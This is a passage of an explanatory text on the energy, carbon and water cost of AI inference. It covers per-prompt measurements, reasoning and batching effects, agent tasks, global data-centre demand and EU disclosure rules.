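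Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, applied this approach to Google's Gemini assistant. They recorded the power that each machine drew, separated its working time from its idle time, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They included the smaller models that route and rank prompts, but left out training, users' devices and outside networks. In May 2025, the median text prompt took 0.24 Wh:

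| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

A narrower method, closer to most published benchmarks, gave 0.10 Wh because it included only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Including all the data centres raises the figure to 0.14 Wh, and adding the rest of the equipment raises it to 0.24 Wh.

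Elsworth and colleagues obtained their median by calculating each model's average energy per prompt, ranking the models by that average, and taking the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. The result hides differences between short and long prompts to that model, and it wouldn't change if a higher-ranked model started to use ten times as much energy. The median fell 33-fold in a year, which they attribute mainly to better models (23-fold) and fuller use of machines (1.4-fold). But the measure doesn't control for answer quality, so moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model counts as an improvement even if the answers get worse.

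Other estimates for ordinary prompts are similar. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 Wh per prompt for efficiently served frontier models, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It also finds that widely cited estimates overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 because they assume conditions that differ from those in a large service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT but did not explain what it covered.

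### Carbon, water and hardware

The carbon emissions of an answer are

energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

Carbon intensity is the grams of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, released per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Companies can calculate it from the grids that supply their data centres (location-based) or adjust it for the clean power they buy (market-based). Google's figures for 2024 were 345 grams location-based and 94 grams market-based. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure, which put emissions from the median prompt's electricity at 0.023 grams. They added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, and reported a total of 0.03 grams. With the location-based figure, the total would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

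Water use has an on-site part, for cooling, and an off-site part, for generating the power:

equipment energy × on-site litres per kWh + total energy × power-station litres per kWh.

Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per median prompt includes only water used on site, at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. Morrison and colleagues report that the Texas data centre that trained Olmo 3 used no water for its closed-loop cooling, but the power stations that supplied it used 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, power generation would add about 0.31 millilitres to Google's figure, more than doubling it. The same computation can therefore use very different amounts of water depending on the cooling system and the local power stations.

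Researchers divide the emissions from making a chip by the hours it will work. Morrison and colleagues use 13 grams per GPU-hour over a four-year life, which comes to 172 of the 4,251 tonnes for the whole Olmo 3 project, or 4%. The estimate is rough because GPU makers don't publish their manufacturing emissions. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions where electricity is cleaner. Google's 0.010 grams are about 30% of its market-based total but only 11% of its location-based one. Idle time raises manufacturing emissions per answer, which double if a chip works half as many hours over its life.

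These choices can make published figures almost impossible to compare. The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a typical 400-token reply, nearly 40 times Google's figure, and 45 millilitres of water, over 170 times Google's. The companies differed in their models, their power supplies and what they counted, so the gap is weak evidence of which chatbot is more efficient.

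### Tests with reasoning on and off

AI Energy Score, a project that rates models' energy efficiency, holds more of these conditions fixed. Each text-generation test gives a model 1,000 prompts on H100 chips, one at a time, and repeats the set ten times. The score counts only GPU energy. Fortune (2025) reported in December that, among 40 open models the project tested, those that reasoned used 30 times as much energy on average as those that couldn't or had reasoning switched off. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 used 50 Wh for the 1,000 prompts without reasoning and 7,626 Wh with it.

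The AI Energy Score leaderboard has even larger gaps for some small models:

| Model | Reasoning off, per answer | Reasoning on, per answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 Wh | 0.55 Wh | 46 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 Wh | 12.8 Wh | 697 |

These ratios probably overstate what a user would see, because the answers without reasoning must have been extremely short. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has 14 billion parameters, so an H100 needs at least 8.5 milliseconds to read its 28 gigabytes of weights for each token. At 300 watts, the 0.018 Wh would last about 0.22 seconds, long enough for at most 26 tokens. Few people use a chatbot for answers that short. A Gemma model with no reasoning mode also used 343 times as much energy in the reasoning test as in the ordinary one, which suggests that the test itself encouraged or allowed much longer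 outputs.

Running one prompt at a time makes models easier to compare, but it also raises every figure. A provider that fills its batches would use far less energy per token in both modes.

### Output length and batch size

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 text, image and video models in 1,858 set-ups, using standard serving software and full batches to come closer to the conditions of a busy service. Language models used an average of 4,625 joules of GPU energy to answer a graduate-level science question with reasoning, compared with 184 for a chat reply without it. The reasoning outputs were about ten times as long and took about 25 times as much energy.

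Energy rose faster than length because long answers need larger key-value caches. In Chung and colleagues' results for one model, Qwen3 32B on a single B200 chip, reasoning answers were 11 times as long as chat answers. At the same batch size of 128, each reasoning token took 1.5 times as much energy because the chip had more cache to read. The chat service could also run 512 requests at once, which cut its energy per token by a further 28%. Together, these differences made a reasoning answer use 23 times as much energy as a chat answer.

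Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five across the study, because an underused chip still draws much of its power. For example, the open model gpt-oss-120b nearly fills the memory of one H100, which limits it to 64 requests at a time. Spreading it over two chips allowed 2,048 requests and cut its lowest energy per token by 68%. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones usually saved energy with large batches, but with batches of 8 to 16 requests it raised energy use in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%.

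The table below gives carbon and water estimates based on the Qwen3 figures. Total energy is GPU energy multiplied by 1.72, the ratio of total energy to AI-chip energy in Google's measurement. The carbon estimates use Google's location-based carbon intensity, and the water estimates use Google's on-site water rate and the Texas figure for power-station water.

| Per answer | Chat reply | Reasoning answer |
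|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| GPU energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| GPU energy | 0.026 Wh | 0.61 Wh |
| Data-centre energy | 0.045 Wh | 1.05 Wh |
| Carbon from electricity | 0.016 grams | 0.36 grams |
| Water, on site and at power stations | 0.11 millilitres | 2.5 millilitres |

The token counts and GPU energy are measurements, while the last three rows depend on the conversion factors. With the factor of about 2.1 that Morrison and colleagues used for their own data centre, the values in those rows would all be about a fifth higher. The two columns also cover different questions, so they compare typical uses of the two modes and do not show how much energy reasoning would add to the same question.

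A median does not show how much energy answers like the one on the right use. If 90% of an assistant's prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the other 10%, which need long reasoning or several model calls, use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is 0.72 Wh. That 10% accounts for 70% of the energy. Estimating a service's electricity use requires the mean, which Google did not publish.

### Several samples

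Extra samples can take little additional energy if the chip would otherwise be underused. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) measured majority voting on grade-school mathematics problems with two small models. Going from one sample to eight in a single batch raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% and roughly doubled its GPU energy, from 631 to 1,286 joules per question. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 69.8% and energy rose by about 64%, from 596 to 975 joules.

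Generating the eight samples one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating them in one batch. The chip running Phi-3-mini drew less power this way, 140 watts instead of 178, but took six times as long.

On a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the batch, eight samples would take nearly eight times the decoding energy of one. Even in these favourable tests, voting raised the energy per correct answer from about 780 to 1,430 joules for Phi-3-mini and from 1,160 to 1,400 for Qwen. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that voting among five samples raised energy use substantially without a proportionate gain in accuracy.

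Using a larger model may be more energy-efficient than adding reasoning to a small one. On coding tasks in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 16.8% and cut energy per question by 40%. Adding reasoning to the small model raised accuracy by a similar amount but used 57% more energy. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model balanced accuracy and energy better than a 1-billion-parameter one with chain of thought. At higher levels of accuracy the ranking reversed, and a 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning gained more accuracy per watt-hour than a 32-billion-parameter model without it.

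### Energy per completed task

The energy used per answer is even less informative for agents, because one task can take dozens of model calls and still fail. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a coding agent on local hardware with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A task could take 50 to 60 calls and up to ten minutes. Each failed attempt used about 3.0 Wh, nearly nine times as much as a failed attempt to answer a question by searching the web. The agent solved 18.8% of its tasks. If successful attempts used as much energy as failed ones, each solved task took about 16 Wh, including the four-fifths used by failed attempts.

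Energy use per question can be far higher in a data centre. The best 70-billion-parameter agent in Kim and colleagues' tests, described earlier, used 158 Wh of GPU energy per question, about 660 times as much as Google's median prompt. That agent ran alone on the machine, so a busy service that batches requests would use much less per question, but batching is unlikely to eliminate a difference that large.

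Token counts and model size are poor substitutes for measuring the energy of the whole task. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three systems of software agents, and the one that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy. It also had the fewest cached tokens, which take much less computation to process than new ones. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), the average energy per run of two coding models with about 7 billion parameters differed by a factor of 6.4. The study recommends comparing energy use only among systems that do the task well enough, since a model that gives up quickly will look efficient.

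Energy per completed task is cost per solved task measured in energy instead of money. It has the same weakness with undetected errors, so a benchmark should report it alongside accuracy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measures energy per task for the whole system, not just the GPU, and so includes the energy used while an agent waits for its tools.

### Electricity use in total

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) That would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.5% to about 3%, by the agency's figures.

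Data centres use most of this electricity for work other than language models, such as storing files, streaming video, processing payments and running companies' software. AI Energy Score cites an estimate of 100 TWh for all AI in 2025, about a fifth of the data-centre total, which includes image and video generation, recommendations and other machine learning. The IEA's category of AI-focused data centres also does not separate language models from other AI, or training from inference.

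Electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres and 3% for world demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects demand from AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more than data centres to the worldwide increase.

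Ordinary chat accounts for very little of the electricity that data centres use. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per query, the 2.5 billion queries that ChatGPT users sent each day in mid-2025 would take 0.22 TWh a year, less than a two-thousandth of data centres' consumption. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If one in ten of those 2.5 billion queries became a coding task at 16 Wh, those tasks would take about 1.5 TWh a year, nearly seven times as much as all 2.5 billion daily queries would take as ordinary chat.

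The IEA also says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that applied to everything AI-focused data centres do, a 50% rise in electricity use would mean they did about 15 times as much work as the year before. The real increase is uncertain because training and the mix of tasks also changed. As with token prices, the figures don't show how much of the growth was a rebound effect.

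### What companies have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are capable enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk.

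The Act doesn't specify how much of this is training and how much is inference. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, it covers only the amount of computation needed for a benchmark task, on the grounds that the energy also depends on hardware and other factors outside the model. A regulator can therefore learn roughly how much computation a model uses per token, but not how much electricity its use consumes.

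A separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. These reports cover whole sites, so they don't show how much energy or water was used for a particular model, or even for AI. Neither rule requires companies to report the energy used for a reasoning answer or an agent's task.

Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report every stage of training, including post-training and synthetic data, and publish at least a multiplier for development. They also ask for each data centre's PUE, water use and power sources. For inference, a useful report would add total energy, number of requests, and mean as well as median energy per request, with separate figures for chat, reasoning and agents. Google's paper shows that a large company can collect this kind of data.

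Customers can also ask suppliers for energy data, and AI Energy Score offers sample contract wording that requires a supplier to provide an energy rating or its own measurements. It accepts proprietary models, which companies can test privately before submitting the log files.

### Using less energy and cleaner electricity

Choosing an appropriate level of reasoning is the most direct way to save energy. In the Qwen3 example, answering every question in reasoning mode uses 1.05 Wh per answer. If only one question in ten needs that mode, perfect routing would cut the average to 0.15 Wh, a saving of 86%. The earlier results on effort settings suggest large savings are possible even among hard tasks.

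Moving work to times or places with cleaner electricity reduces carbon emissions but not energy use. If a job uses 100 kilowatt-hours, running it when the grid emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour instead of 500 avoids 30 kilograms of emissions. Operators can delay training runs, synthetic data generation and overnight batches until the grid is cleaner, but they can't delay chat replies because users are waiting for them.

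But waiting for cleaner electricity is expensive if it leaves chips idle. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, a working H100 uses about 1.25 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, including its share of the server and building, and causes 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour, pausing the chip until electricity is completely clean costs about $4,800 per tonne of emissions avoided, many times the price of a carbon permit in Europe. Shifting work makes more sense when chips would be idle anyway, for example overnight, or when a company can choose between data centres with spare capacity.

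AI Energy Score recommends using a grid's average carbon intensity for accounting. A company deciding when to run a job should use the marginal intensity, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of whichever power station would meet the extra demand. A grid that runs mostly on nuclear power has a low average, but may still burn gas to meet a sudden increase in demand. Some data centres bypass the grid, and the IEA expects them to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. An efficient gas plant emits about 402 grams per kilowatt-hour, so using a cleaner local grid's average would understate such a site's emissions.

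Flexible data centres could also help the grid. The IEA suggests faster grid connections for operators that agree to cut their demand when supplies are short, and expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. This flexibility could avoid some spending on new power lines and generators, but it could also allow more data centres to open sooner, so it would not necessarily reduce total electricity use.

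### Small per person, large in total

Measurements so far suggest that an individual's chat use has a very small footprint. Someone who sends 30 median prompts a day uses about 2.6 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a 100-watt television for 26 hours. Giving up a chatbot would help the environment little compared with almost any change to heating or travel. Some supporters of AI add that it could save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if barriers to wider use are removed. Much of that saving would come from controlling industrial equipment, which does not require chatbots.

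The opposing argument is that a small amount per prompt can add up across billions of prompts. The per-prompt figures also leave out training, and they describe the kind of use whose energy consumption is growing least. The effects are also concentrated in particular places. The IEA says that the largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, and that data centres are on course to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand by 2030. A region that has to build power stations and lines for data centres may see higher bills or more gas generation, even if the increase barely changes world totals. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

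Both arguments can be right because they apply to different decisions. The small footprint of a chat prompt is a good reason for individuals not to feel guilty about asking questions, but it is a poor guide for a company running thousands of agents or a government planning a grid. University of Michigan (2026) quotes Mosharaf Chowdhury, one of Chung's co-authors, as saying that people who worry about AI's energy use are often too pessimistic and those who want more data centres too optimistic, which he blames on the lack of direct measurements. That gap has narrowed for chat since Google published its figures, but the public evidence on agents, which could matter far more to future demand, still comes mainly from small open models on test machines.
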